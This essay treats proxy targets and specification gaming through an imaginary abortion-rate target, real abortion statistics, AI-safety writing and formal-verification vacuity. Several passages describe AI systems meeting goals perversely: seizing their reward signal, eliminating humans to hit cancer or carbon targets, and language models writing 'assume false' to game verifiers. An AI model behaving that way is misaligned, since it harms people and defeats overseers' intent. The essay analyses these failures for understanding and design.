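# Meeting a policy target in unwanted ways: the abortion-rate example and the choice of a proxy measure

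## The example and the terms it needs

Governments, hospitals and companies often state their goals as numbers, such as a lower crime rate or a shorter waiting list. Each number stands in for a goal that is harder to write down, and people sometimes reach the number in a way that leaves the real goal unmet or makes things worse. Economists have long discussed this problem, often as Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Researchers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) took it up because a machine might search for the best score far more thoroughly than any ministry could. An imaginary case about abortion policy shows the problem in a simple form.

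Suppose a ministry tells a planner to make the abortion rate as low as possible. The planner could be a committee, a consultant or a computer program, so long as it compares plans and picks the one with the lowest rate. Most people who hear the instruction think of contraception, sex education, money for poor mothers or legal restrictions. Preventing all conception would score better than any of these, because the rate would fall to zero, the lowest possible value, once existing pregnancies ended within nine months or so. A world without people would also have no abortions.

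A planner told to achieve a low abortion rate could follow the instruction exactly by sterilizing the whole population against its will. Almost nobody who gives that instruction wants a world without conception, let alone one without people. The instruction fails to exclude such outcomes, and this is a problem whatever one thinks about abortion.

### Goal, measure, proxy, target, specification, optimum

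A *goal* is what the people setting a policy want to be true of the world. Goals are often half-formed, and two ministers may back the same policy with different goals in mind. A *measure* is a quantity that someone can compute from records. One example is the abortion rate, which statisticians usually give as the number of abortions in a year per 1,000 women of reproductive age. Pike (2025) reports a rate of 21.1 for England and Wales in 2022, the highest since the Abortion Act of 1967, and 15.4 for the United States in 2024. Pike's paper, *Abortion and Poverty*, is a position paper for the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, a British anti-abortion group.

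A measure becomes a *proxy* when people use it in place of a goal that they cannot measure or write down. A minister who reads the figure of 21.1 as a sign of how many women became pregnant without meaning to is using it as a proxy, though to a demographer it may be just a statistic. A *target* is a measure together with the value or direction that somebody asks for, such as "an abortion rate below 10" or "an abortion rate as low as possible". The *specification* is everything the policymakers have written down about what they want, which includes the target and any conditions, such as a budget or a ban on coercion. In the example as it stands, they have added no conditions, so the specification is only the target.

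The *optimum* is the available plan that scores best on the specification. In 2007 Spain introduced a one-off payment for every birth, and Pike reports an estimate that the abortion rate fell by 5 percent as soon as the government announced it. A fall of that size would lower the rate in England and Wales from 21.1 to about 20. The American rate stayed at around 29 for most of the 1980s, then took about three decades to fall to 14.4, which is a very large change by the standards of public policy. Ending conception would lower the rate in England and Wales from 21.1 to zero in under a year, so it scores far better than the Spanish payment on a specification that contains only the rate.

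An *unwanted optimum* is an optimum that the people who set the target would reject on seeing it. The definition covers only available plans, and a real health ministry has neither the means nor the legal power to end conception. Its best-scoring plan will therefore be much less extreme, and the gap in its target may go unnoticed for years.

### Why people want a low rate

Whether the optimum is unwanted depends on what people wanted, and people differ a good deal in what they want on abortion. Pike argues that it makes sense to ask whether to reduce the rate only if abortion is wrong or at least "morally troublesome", a condition that many of his opponents could accept. If it is neither, he argues, the rate is irrelevant, or at most a matter of costs and benefits. He then gives harm to women, if abortion causes any, as a further moral reason to want fewer abortions.

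The condition is persuasive if a low abortion rate is a goal in itself. A person who regards abortion as ordinary medical care has no more reason to want a low abortion rate for its own sake than to want a low rate of appendectomies. But the condition is too strict if the rate is a proxy. Most abortions follow a pregnancy that the woman did not plan, and she may have been much better off never having to make the decision, so people who see nothing wrong in abortion can still want the rate to fall.

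At least four goals may stand behind the target.

- Preventing fetal deaths. On this view a fetus has a claim to life, perhaps as strong as a child's, and each abortion is a death that somebody should have prevented.
- Preventing unintended pregnancy. Here the abortion is a late sign of an earlier misfortune, and the aim is that women become pregnant when they choose to.
- Protecting women's health. Some people think abortion itself harms women, which others dispute. Others are worried about unsafe procedures, or about the risks of pregnancies that women did not want in the first place.
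- Securing more births. A government that fears a shrinking population may count each abortion as a birth that did not happen.

One person can hold several of these at once, and a parliamentary coalition will usually include people who hold different ones and have never had to distinguish between them.

Ending conception by force clearly fails the fourth goal, since it produces no births. It meets the other three as briefly stated, because without conception no fetus dies, no pregnancy is unintended, and no woman suffers a complication of abortion or childbirth. But the people who hold these goals would still reject it. Those who want to save fetuses want them to be born and live, and the plan saves none. (Most of them would also consider forced sterilization a grave wrong in itself.) Those who want fewer unintended pregnancies want each woman to decide whether to become pregnant, and the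 plan takes that decision away from every woman, including those hoping for a child. Sterilizing a healthy woman against her will is itself an injury, so the plan also fails those who want to protect women's health.

Someone who cared only that no fetus is ever killed would have to welcome the plan, though it is hard to think of anyone who holds that view. Replacing the rate with a one-line statement of the goal therefore does not automatically rule out the bad plan, because the statement may be as incomplete as the rate was.

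Under another plan, people choose to use contraception and the abortion rate falls by half. Anyone who wants to prevent unintended pregnancy will call this a clear success. The plan is probably good for women's health too, though the side effects of some methods have to be weighed against the procedures and pregnancies avoided. Many people who want to prevent fetal deaths welcome the fall because fewer fetuses die, but others object to methods they believe can stop an embryo from implanting, and the Catholic Church rejects artificial contraception altogether. A government that wants more births will probably see the plan as a setback, since some of the pregnancies it prevents would have ended in a birth.

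So the same plan, with the same effect on the abortion rate, counts as a success or a failure depending on why people wanted the rate to fall. A statistician cannot tell which it is from only the rates before and after the plan.

### A false zero and a true one

A ministry can also report a zero that is false. Clinics might record abortions as some other procedure or stop sending in their returns, and the published table would then show no abortions while women continued to have them. This is fraud or bad bookkeeping, and the familiar remedies are audits, a second source of data, and penalties for false returns.

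None of these remedies helps when conception has really ended. Auditors could visit every clinic in the country and would still confirm the figure, because it is correct. In the abortion example, the planner achieves a true zero, but by means nobody wanted.

Soares (2015) draws a similar distinction for AI in a footnote to *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He considers a system that learns from a reward signal its users control, and argues that a sufficiently intelligent one would behave as they intend only until it could take control of the signal. He concludes that designers must state goals in terms of outcomes in the world. A ministry that pays its officials according to the figure on a form faces much the same danger, and would do better to pay them according to what happens in the clinics. But this addresses only forged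 figures. The goal "no abortions take place" already describes an outcome in the world, and universal sterilization would still achieve it.

The two failures are sometimes grouped together. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the word "wireheading" for a system that manipulates its own reward signal, and treats it as another way of granting a request badly. For policy it is better to keep them separate, partly because a ministry that has paid for good statistics may wrongly think it has dealt with both.

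### Midas, the cancer cure and perverse instantiation

Stories about requests met in unwanted ways are ancient. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and once the gods granted this he could no longer eat. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has used the Midas comparison for years. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, quotes him on a robot that brilliantly pursues the wrong objective. In an interview (Russell and Woodson, 2020), he adds the genie who grants three wishes, the last of which is always to undo the first two. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) attributes the problem to people's imperfect ability to state their preferences completely and correctly. The ministry left out nearly everything it values about people having children, just as Midas left out his need to eat.

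Soares imagines a very capable machine tasked with finding a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the patient. The task doesn't rule out stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people as test subjects. The patient gets well, but everyone else is harmed along the way. In a cruder version, from an AI-safety FAQ entry called *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?*, the machine eradicates cancer by eradicating every living thing that might develop it. That version is much closer to the abortion example, because the problem disappears along with everything that could have it.

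A climate example from Russell is closer still in content. In the *New York Times*, Russell (2019) asked what would happen if a superintelligent control system had the job of returning carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and settled on reducing the human population to zero. Wells, in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?*, reports a radio interview in which Russell suggested that a system forbidden to kill anyone might persuade people to have fewer children, which would lead to the same result more slowly.

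Bostrom calls this pattern "perverse instantiation". *Superintelligence 12* explains that the AI does what you ask, but the easiest way to do it turns out to be unforeseen and destructive. Its example is a machine with the goal of making people smile, which manipulates their facial muscles or brain chemistry instead of making them happier. The term means nearly the same as "unwanted optimum", though Bostrom's subject is AI, and the word "perverse" suggests malice that need not be present. One reader in the group's discussion contrasts such a machine with fictional genies, which set out to trick people, whereas the machine acts exactly to achieve its goal, at the expense of whatever the goal left out. Soares likewise denies that the machine deliberately misreads its instructions. He thinks the fault is that the instructions omit some of the things that matter.

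People new to the example often reply that any planner clever enough to end conception would be clever enough to know what the ministry meant. The usual answer is that the planner would know, but that knowing would not make it do what the ministry wanted. Soares observes that humans can learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure only for reproduction without concluding that contraceptives are abhorrent. In a May 2024 note on his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, insists that the essay was always about how complicated human values are, and never about what a superintelligence would be unable to understand. One reader takes a less generous view of the older literature, arguing in a comment on the essay *Varieties of Doom* that Bostrom did grant that a superintelligence would understand, but assumed that its less capable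 predecessors would not.

The usual answer shows that a planner could understand the ministry perfectly and still end conception, but it gives no reason to expect that such a planner would do so. A human civil servant given the same instruction would dismiss the sterilization plan at once, if she thought of it at all. The example assumes a planner that ranks plans only by the abortion rate, and evidence is needed to tell how closely any actual official or machine resembles that planner.

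## How each version of the target can be met

"A low abortion rate" can refer to several calculations, and each can be minimized in its own unwanted way. The choice also matters for ordinary policies, because contraception programs and abortion bans affect different parts of the calculation.

### Count, rate and ratio

The abortion *count* is the number of abortions in a place over some period, usually a year. The abortion *rate* is the count per 1,000 women of reproductive age (15 to 44 or 15 to 49, depending on the statistics). The abortion *ratio* is the count per 100 pregnancies or per 100 live births. Christianity Daily's *Global Abortions Surpass 73 Million in 2025* gives all three for the United States in 2020: a count of 930,160, a rate of 14.4, and a ratio of about one in five pregnancies, excluding miscarriages. That ratio is 20 per 100 pregnancies but 25 per 100 live births, because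 if 20 of 100 pregnancies end in abortion, the other 80 end in birth. Anyone comparing published ratios has to check which denominator each uses.

One of the three measures can fall while another stays the same. Suppose a town has 20 abortions and 80 births in a year, and the next year couples have 20 more wanted babies. The ratio falls from 20 to about 17 abortions per 100 pregnancies, although the number of abortions hasn't changed. If a tenth of the women leave the country instead, the count will probably fall by about a tenth while the rate stays the same. Neither change addresses people's reasons for wanting fewer abortions.

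### The factors inside the rate

The rate is easier to understand as a sum with two parts:

> abortion rate = (unintended pregnancies per 1,000 women × share of them that end in abortion) + abortions of intended pregnancies per 1,000 women

In this literature, a pregnancy is unintended if the woman did not want to become pregnant at that time or at all. The last term includes abortions of intended pregnancies, such as when a woman who wanted a child ends the pregnancy after a grave diagnosis.

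The Guttmacher Institute's *New Estimates Show Worldwide Decrease in Unintended Pregnancies* (2020) reports that there were 64 unintended pregnancies a year for every 1,000 women worldwide in 2015–2019, and that 61 percent of these pregnancies ended in abortion, which makes 39 abortions a year per 1,000 women. Few countries have complete records, so most of these numbers come from a statistical model that Bearak, Popinchalk and colleagues (2020) built to estimate unintended pregnancies and abortions together. The institute is an American research organization that supports legal abortion, but opponents of abortion also use its numbers.

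*Undesired Births, Contraception, and Abortion Before and After the Cairo Consensus* (Bearak, Leong and colleagues, 2025) extends the estimates to 2020–2024. It uses "undesired" where most researchers use "unintended" and concentrates on births, but its rounded figures are enough to calculate a new abortion rate.

1. Women had about 36 million undesired births a year, and there were 2.1 abortions for each of them, or about 76 million abortions.
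2. The model allows for one miscarriage for every five births and one for every ten abortions. Adding these gives about 126 million undesired pregnancies, of which abortions make up 60 percent.
3. There were 32 undesired births per 1,000 women who wanted to avoid pregnancy, which implies about 1.1 billion such women. They were 57 percent of all women of reproductive age, so the total was a little under 2 billion.
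4. Dividing 126 million pregnancies by that total gives 64 per 1,000 women, and 64 × 0.60 is about 38 abortions per 1,000 women.

The difference between 39 and 38 is far too small to be meaningful, because the number of undesired births alone has an uncertainty range of 32 to 40 million. For lack of data, the model also assumes that no desired pregnancies are aborted, so the true share is probably a little below 60 percent.

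According to the Guttmacher Institute, there were 79 unintended pregnancies per 1,000 women in 1990–1994, and 51 percent of them ended in abortion, which gives an abortion rate of about 40 per 1,000. By 2015–2019 the unintended pregnancy rate had fallen by almost a fifth, but the share ending in abortion had risen by ten percentage points, so the abortion rate barely changed. A ministry that looked only at the abortion rate would have concluded that very little had happened in 25 years. People who want to prevent unintended pregnancy had good reason to be pleased, even though there was almost no progress for those who want to prevent fetal deaths.

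Sedgh and Bearak (2025), in *Unintended pregnancy and gender inequality worldwide*, take the breakdown further by calculating a rate for only the women who wish to avoid pregnancy, since only they can have an unintended one. In Sub-Saharan Africa there are 91 unintended pregnancies for every 1,000 women, but 207 for every 1,000 who wish to avoid pregnancy, because only 43 percent of women there do. Over 30 years the first rate fell by 12 percent and the second by 30 percent. The share of women wanting to avoid pregnancy must have grown by about a quarter over the same years, which hid much of the improvement.

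This breakdown also suggests a way to lower unintended pregnancy without contraception. A government could try to use propaganda to make women stop wishing to avoid pregnancy, since no pregnancy is unintended if no woman wishes to avoid it.

### The versions and their unwanted optima

A planner could reach an abortion rate of zero by ending conception or by stopping every pregnant woman from having an abortion. People who notice such a plan usually want to change the measure or add a *patch*, which is a condition that excludes an unwanted optimum someone has already noticed. The table covers the measures first and then two patches.

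| Version of the target | Unwanted optimum | Next change someone might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest abortion count | A world with no people. Ending conception also gives zero. | Divide by the number of women |
| Lowest rate per 1,000 women | No conception. With no women at all the rate is 0/0, which has no value. | Divide by pregnancies instead |
| Lowest ratio per 100 pregnancies | Forcing every pregnant woman to carry to term. With no pregnancies the ratio is 0/0. | Go back to the rate and require a minimum number of births |
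| Lowest rate, with a floor on births | Forcing women to conceive and give birth until births reach the floor | Require each woman's consent |
| Lowest rate, with a floor on births and a consent rule | Pressuring or deceiving women into consenting, or falsifying the forms | Define free consent and audit the forms |

Whether a plan with a 0/0 entry can meet the target depends on how the software or rule book treats undefined results. If the program records 0/0 as zero, a world without women gets a perfect score. If the program discards undefined results, the planner need only leave one woman alive who cannot conceive, and the rate is then zero divided by one. Real statistical offices face a harmless form of the same problem when a small district has no pregnancies in a quarter and someone must decide what to print for the ratio.

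Switching from the rate to the ratio makes some things worse. A planner that minimizes the rate has no particular reason to force anyone to give birth, because preventing pregnancies works just as well. But preventing all pregnancies may leave the ratio undefined, so a planner that minimizes the ratio would instead force women who are already pregnant to give birth.

The floor on births has a similar effect. It serves a reasonable purpose, ensuring that there is a future generation, but a planner that must produce, say, 600,000 births with no abortions will do best by controlling both conception and pregnancy. If the floor is low enough for voluntary births to meet it, the planner has no need to force anyone to conceive, though it could still force women with unintended pregnancies to continue them.

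A consent rule excludes open force if the consent records are honest. But a woman may sign because an official has told her that she will otherwise lose her benefits, or because nobody has told her what the procedure does. Her signature may also be forged. Officials with a sterilization quota to fill have a motive to accept such signatures. The next patch would have to define free and informed consent, which is much harder than specifying a number of births, and the series of patches may never end.

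### What contraception does

Ordinary policies act on the same factors as the plans in the table. Contraception programs, for example, aim to reduce the number of unintended pregnancies. The evidence that they reduce abortions is fairly strong, although much of it comes from models and comparisons over time.

A mid-2000s article from the Guttmacher Institute estimates that publicly funded family planning in the United States prevented 1.3 million unintended pregnancies a year, which would have led to about 632,000 abortions and raised the national abortion rate by 40 percent. California had extended subsidized family planning to more low-income women, and University of California researchers estimated that this prevented 213,000 unintended pregnancies and 82,000 abortions in 2002. Because prevented pregnancies can't be observed, both estimates depend on a judgment about which methods women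 would have used without the program. If many of them would have paid for the same pills themselves, the true effect is smaller.

Preventing a pregnancy does not always prevent an abortion. In the national estimate, about half of the prevented pregnancies would have ended in abortion, and in the Californian one, somewhat less than two in five. Most of the others would have ended in births.

In *What will and won't happen when abortion is banned*, Oberman (2022) calls contraception the single most effective way to help people avoid unwanted pregnancies. She is a law professor who describes herself as an unambivalent supporter of abortion rights. She reports that the unintended pregnancy rate fell from 44.7 to 37.9 percent when the Affordable Care Act required American insurers to cover contraception. These percentages are presumably shares of pregnancies rather than rates per 1,000 women.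 Other things may have changed in the same years, so the fall is weaker evidence than a comparison with similar people whom the law did not affect.

Her figures for wealthy countries cover about 25 years, up to 2014. Unintended pregnancy fell by 30 percent, and the abortion rate fell by about 41 percent, from 46 to 27 per 1,000 women. Fewer unintended pregnancies account for most of that drop. To explain the rest, the share of unintended pregnancies ending in abortion would also have had to fall, by about a sixth.

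Eastern Europe and Central Asia may be the clearest cases of contraception replacing abortion. Eastern Europe had 7.4 abortions for every undesired birth in the late 1970s and 2.2 in 2020–2024. Bearak and colleagues attribute the change there largely to women switching from abortion to contraception once more methods became available. The change resembles the imaginary plan in which people choose contraception and the abortion rate falls by half.

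Their figures for Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand together are harder to judge. Between 1990–1994 and 2020–2024, modern contraceptive use rose from 71 to 81 percent of the women who wanted to avoid pregnancy, and abortions per undesired birth fell from 3.1 to 1.2. But the rate of undesired births barely changed, going from 22 to 20 per 1,000 women wanting to avoid pregnancy. It would have fallen to 15 if women had kept ending the same share of undesired pregnancies. Bearak and colleagues write that women who became pregnant without wanting to became less likely "to want or be able to obtain an abortion". The ratio of abortions to births is the same whether a woman decides she wants the child after all, which almost anyone would consider a success, or can't get an appointment for an abortion, which isn't one.

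A ministry that replaced the target "few abortions" with "few undesired births" would be choosing a target that abortion helps to meet. In much of Asia, abortion figures rose as undesired births fell. In Central and Southern Asia, undesired births fell from 85 to 21 per 1,000 women wanting to avoid pregnancy, while abortions rose from 0.9 to 4.2 for every undesired birth. Bearak and colleagues estimate that undesired births worldwide would now be 36 percent more common if contraceptive use had not changed since the early 1990s, and 58 percent more common if the use of abortion had not. They stress that these comparisons are descriptive and do not establish causes.

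### What bans do

A ban is meant to reduce the share of unintended pregnancies that end in abortion, and it leaves the number of those pregnancies mostly unchanged. People who think bans fail usually compare countries. Medical Xpress (2020) reports 73 unintended pregnancies and 36 abortions a year per 1,000 women in countries that restrict abortion, and 58 unintended pregnancies and 40 abortions in countries where it is broadly legal. China and India weigh heavily in these averages, and without them the abortion rate is higher in the restrictive countries, according to the Guttmacher Institute. Oberman similarly compares Latin America, which has some of the strictest laws in the world and 32 abortions per 1,000 women, with Western Europe, which has relatively liberal laws and 12 abortions per 1,000 women.

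These comparisons show that a country can have a strict law and a high abortion rate, but they are weak evidence about the law's effect. On the figures from Medical Xpress, about 49 percent of unintended pregnancies end in abortion in the restrictive countries and about 69 percent in the others. If women in the restrictive countries ended 69 percent of theirs, the abortion rate there would be about 50 instead of 36. The numbers are therefore consistent with bans preventing many abortions, but they don't establish it. Religion, poverty and the distance to a clinic also affect whether women end a pregnancy, and China and India raise the 69 percent figure considerably.

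Changes over time are somewhat more informative. In countries that restrict abortion, the share of unintended pregnancies ending in abortion rose from 36 percent in 1990–1994 to 50 percent in 2015–2019. Any influence the laws had on women's decisions seems to have weakened. The likely reason is misoprostol, a cheap ulcer drug that also causes abortion. Oberman says that on its own it works in about 90 percent of cases, and the World Health Organization (WHO) lists it as an essential medicine, which makes it hard to ban. Global Issues' *WHO publishes first-ever country estimates on unintended pregnancy, abortion* (2022) reports that even in countries that prohibit abortion completely, up to 68 percent of unintended pregnancies end in one.

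The data behind all of this are sparse, especially where abortion is illegal. Bearak and colleagues found official statistics they could treat as complete for only 36 countries. The Guttmacher Institute acknowledged that when researchers first published estimates for 150 individual countries, 87 of those countries had no earlier reliable study of how common abortion was. Surveys do not make up for the missing data, because women underreport abortions to interviewers.

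Legalizing abortion doesn't guarantee that abortions are recorded. Nepal legalized abortion up to 12 weeks in 2002, but Medical Xpress cites a study that found 184,000 illegal abortions there in 2014, about 57 percent of the total. High prices at legal clinics were one reason. A count based on legal clinics' reports would have missed more than half of the country's abortions.

Romania is the best-known case of a government banning abortion to raise the birth rate. Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime outlawed it in 1966. The mid-2000s article from the Guttmacher Institute, which uses WHO data, describes how deaths from abortion soared after the ban and fell quickly when the country legalized abortion again after Ceaușescu's overthrow. For anyone whose goal was women's health, the policy was a disaster. The deaths are also good evidence that illegal abortion continued on a large scale, whatever the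 official count was. But they don't show how many pregnancies ended in a birth because of the ban, which is what the regime wanted to know.

A ban today would probably kill fewer women than Romania's did, because abortion pills are much safer than the methods women used then. Bearak and colleagues credit the pills with making abortion safer in countries that prohibit it. The pills also make a ban harder to enforce, so Romania's experience may be a poor guide to a ban's effect on births as well.

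### The United States since 2022

In June 2022 the Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* ended the national right to abortion and let states ban it. By the end of 2025, thirteen states had total bans with limited exceptions and six more banned abortion after six or twelve weeks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Fewer patients traveled for abortions in 2025 as telehealth care increased*. The national count still rose. *Full-Year Estimates Show Overall Stability in Abortion Incidence* (Maddow-Zimet and Forouzan, 2026) estimates that American clinicians provided 1,126,000 abortions in 2025, compared with 1,124,000 in 2024. The 2025 figure is 21 percent above that for 2020, according to OSV News' *US saw more than 1.12 million abortions in 2025*.

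People on opposite sides of the abortion debate nearly agree on the total number of abortions. The total in *Abortions Killed 1,129,000 Babies in America in 2025* (Steupert, 2026), written for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, the research arm of an anti-abortion organization, is within half a percent of Guttmacher's.

When bans stopped people from getting abortions at local clinics, many got them elsewhere or by another method. In 2023 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed doctors to prescribe the abortion drug mifepristone without an in-person appointment. Several states that support access also passed shield laws, which protect clinicians who prescribe to patients in states with bans. NPR's *Despite state bans and restrictions, the number of abortions in the U.S* (2026) describes a woman in Atlanta who learned she was pregnant three days after Georgia's six-week limit. She filled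 in a form on a Massachusetts group's website, and the pills came in the mail about a week later.

About 91,000 women in states with total bans got abortion pills through telehealth in 2025, up from 74,000 (OSV News) or 72,000 (The News) in 2024. Another 62,000 traveled to a different state, down from 74,000 in 2024, so pills by mail were replacing some of the journeys. The Guttmacher Institute's *New Guttmacher Analysis Shows that as Access to Telehealth Abortion Increased* (October 2026) found that travel between states had declined as telehealth access grew. Before *Dobbs*, between 19,000 and 25,000 women a year left those states for an abortion.

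In a state that bans abortion, the measured result therefore depends heavily on which abortions are counted. Louisiana's clinics may accurately report almost none, but NPR reports that abortions in the state, including those with mailed pills, rose from about 2,500 in 2023 to more than 9,000 in 2025. Louisiana's attorney general told a Senate committee that unless the FDA changed its rules, the state's efforts would be "all but futile". If the legislature had aimed only to end abortions in the state's clinics, it would have met that target.

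Even the national total is too low, because it leaves out pills from community networks and overseas pharmacies, pills that women order in case they need them later, and the few abortions that states with total bans still permit. OSV News quotes the Guttmacher Institute as saying that abortions without a clinician have probably increased since *Dobbs*. Steupert told the outlet that no federal law requires states to collect abortion data, so researchers depend on whatever each state collects.

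The bans may still have prevented some abortions, because the total might have risen further without them. It rose while some states were closing clinics and telehealth was making abortion easier to get almost everywhere. Christian Today's *Over a million abortions took place in the US last year* reports that telehealth's share of all American abortions rose from 5 percent in April 2022 to 29 percent in December 2025.

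Supporters of bans point to states where bans ended. Michael New, a researcher at the Charlotte Lozier Institute, told Christian Today's source that abortions in Missouri and North Dakota rose dramatically in 2025, after the states' bans fell in 2024. In Wisconsin, the number rose from 1,300 in 2023 to 6,100 in 2024 as clinics resumed work, according to Guttmacher figures quoted by the anti-abortion group Live Action. These changes are large, but the figures count abortions within a state. Some of the additional women in Wisconsin would otherwise have driven to Illinois, so the ban had only changed where such women had abortions. A count by state of residence would show how many, if it included pills sent by mail.

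Births are a better measure because registrars record almost every one, whereas an abortion with pills from abroad may appear in no record. An unexpected rise in births after a ban is therefore good evidence that some women carried pregnancies they would otherwise have ended. New says that several analyses of state birth data have found such an effect, and in LifeSiteNews' *Guttmacher Institute claims abortion numbers increased in US last year* he puts the number of lives saved in the thousands. The national abortion total could still rise, because even 10,000 prevented abortions would be less than 1 percent of 1.1 million, and the growth of telehealth could easily outweigh them.

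Some opponents of bans accept that bans prevent some abortions. The mid-2000s Guttmacher article says that criminalization would reduce abortion but "by no means eliminate" it. Oberman, writing just before *Dobbs*, expected the national rate to fall only temporarily, if at all, but she also expected bans to make some women carry pregnancies to term. She thought these would mostly be young, poor, Black and brown women, who have the most trouble traveling or finding reliable information about pills.

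Oberman relies on the Turnaway study for evidence of what happens to women who cannot get an abortion. The study followed hundreds of women over ten years, including some whom clinics had turned away because their pregnancies were too far along. By her account, 91 percent of those who gave birth or were denied care went on to raise the child, and 72 percent of the children lived in poverty, compared with 55 percent of children whose mothers had received a wanted abortion. Someone who wants to prevent fetal deaths can accept these figures and still count the births as a success. But the ban does not serve the goal of preventing unintended pregnancy, because it affected the women only after they were pregnant.

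## Why the absence of something can be achieved by removing its preconditions

An abortion requires a pregnancy, and a pregnancy requires a woman who can conceive. Removing either precondition eliminates abortion, and any target defined only as the absence of something has the same weakness. Logicians described this pattern long ago, and engineers who check computer chips encounter it often enough that they have built tests for it.

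### Vacuous truth

"No pregnancy ends in abortion" means the same as "every pregnancy ends in some other way". In modern logic, a sentence of the form "every A is B" is *vacuously true* when there are no As, because only an A that is not B could make it false. In a country without pregnancies, "every pregnancy ends in a birth" is therefore vacuously true, and so is "every pregnancy ends in abortion". In Aristotle's logic, "every A is B" implies that at least one A exists. Everyday speech is closer to Aristotle's logic, since a minister who promises that every pregnancy will end in a birth assumes that there will be pregnancies.

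*Vacuous satisfaction* means meeting a condition about certain cases by making sure no such case arises. A landlord who promises to answer every telephone complaint within a day can keep the promise by disconnecting the phone.

To test whether a target can be met by removing its preconditions, one can ask what happens to it as cases disappear. If "every A is B" is true of a population, it is also true of any part of that population, so a planner can keep removing members without making it false. The same goes for "no X" and "every A is followed by B". Removing cases also helps meet "as few X as possible", because it never raises the count, and the count is zero when no cases are left. By contrast, "at least 600,000 births a year" becomes false once the planner has removed enough people. For some targets, the result depends on who is removed. "Every pregnant woman has a midwife" remains true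 if the pregnant women disappear, but not if the midwives do.

Ending conception met three of the four goals behind the abortion target, as briefly stated, because each of those three was the absence of something. The fourth, more births, requires something to exist. A goal's wording can be misleading, though. A planner could meet "Every woman who wants a child has one" by making women stop wanting children, even though it sounds like a promise of births.

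### How engineers detect it

In *model checking*, a program checks whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a model of a chip or a piece of software. A common property is that every request is eventually followed by a grant, for example when a component asks to use shared memory. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking the security of chip designs, points out that this property holds vacuously if no component ever sends a request. A typing error may have disabled the request signal, but the engineer sees the same "passed" as for a working design. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes this as a major practical problem, since a successful check does not guarantee that the system meets the intended requirement.

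Beer and colleagues devised an efficient test for a restricted set of properties, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to richer logics, according to Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*. The test changes part of the property and checks it again. With G for "at every moment" and F for "at some later moment or now", the two versions in the example are:

> original: G(request → F grant)
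>
> changed: G(request → F false)

1. The engineer checks the original property and continues only if it holds.
2. She replaces "grant" with "false", something that can never happen. The changed property says that an impossible event follows every request, which can be true only if there are no requests.
3. She checks the changed property. If it holds, the original held vacuously, because it made no difference what followed a request.
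4. If the changed property fails, the counterexample is a run that contains a request. The original property holds in every run, so a grant follows the request in this one too. Engineers call it an *interesting witness*, and they can read through it to see whether the system does what they meant.

Under Beer and colleagues' definition, a part of the property is irrelevant if replacing it with any other formula leaves the result unchanged. For "grant", it is enough to try "false". "Grant" stands to the right of the arrow, where "false" is the hardest formula to satisfy, so a system that passes with "false" would pass with anything. Testing for irrelevant parts therefore adds about one check for each part of the property. If the same part occurs in several places, one replacement may not be enough, and no fast general method is known.

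The engineer can also replace "request" with "true". The changed property then requires that a grant always comes eventually, whether or not anyone has asked for it. A pedestrian light that turns green every minute passes this check even if its button is broken. Its property is vacuous by the definition, because pressing the button makes no difference, but pedestrians still get across. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, reports that engineers do not regard every vacuity they find as a problem, and cases like this may be part of the reason. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman therefore propose ranking the results by importance.

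Programs that prove software correct have a similar loophole. A specification that applies only to inputs meeting the condition "false" applies to no inputs, so every program satisfies it. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to write specifications and rewards them for the share of deliberately wrong results that a specification rejects. An empty specification rejects none, so it gets none of this reward. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) had to penalize models for writing "assume false", which lets a verifier prove anything.

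### Controllers that break their own assumptions

In model checking, a person has usually designed the system, and vacuity tends to be a mistake. In *reactive synthesis*, a program designs the system. Given assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must give, the program searches for a controller that makes the statement "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold" true. The controller fails only if the assumptions hold and the guarantees do not, so it can succeed by making an assumption false.

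Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises the club's owners that the team will win if none of his players is injured. If the team is losing near the end of the match, he can keep his promise by injuring one of them.

In the technical example, the controller must answer each request with a grant at the next step. The specification assumes that the environment sends infinitely many requests and never sends a new one before it has received a grant. If the controller never grants anything, the environment sends one request and then has to wait forever, so it cannot send infinitely many. The controller has broken its guarantee, but it has also made the assumptions impossible to meet, so it satisfies the specification.

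*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that real tools regularly produce such controllers. It describes two robots in a maze of six cells. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, on the assumption that the other robot keeps visiting the other two. A synthesis tool called slugs produced a controller that waits for the other robot to leave the lower left corner, moves in and stays there forever. The other robot can never return to that corner, which makes the assumption false, so the parked robot meets its specification. A sensible controller would wait for the other robot to pass and then move on. Maoz and Ringert examined 79 specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* and found that such loopholes were common.

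Many tools work with GR(1), a restricted class of specifications for which synthesis is fast. In these tools the "if" is stricter. The controller may not violate a safety guarantee until the environment has violated a safety assumption. A safety guarantee is one whose violation occurs at a definite moment. This rules out the controller that never grants anything, because it misses its deadline at the next step. But if the guarantee is only that a grant comes *eventually*, the controller can withhold grants forever, because at no moment has it definitely failed.

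Designers can also check in advance that the environment could meet its assumptions whatever the controller did. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong. In the maze, for example, the controlled robot can always block a corner, so the maze fails the check even though a sensible controller exists.

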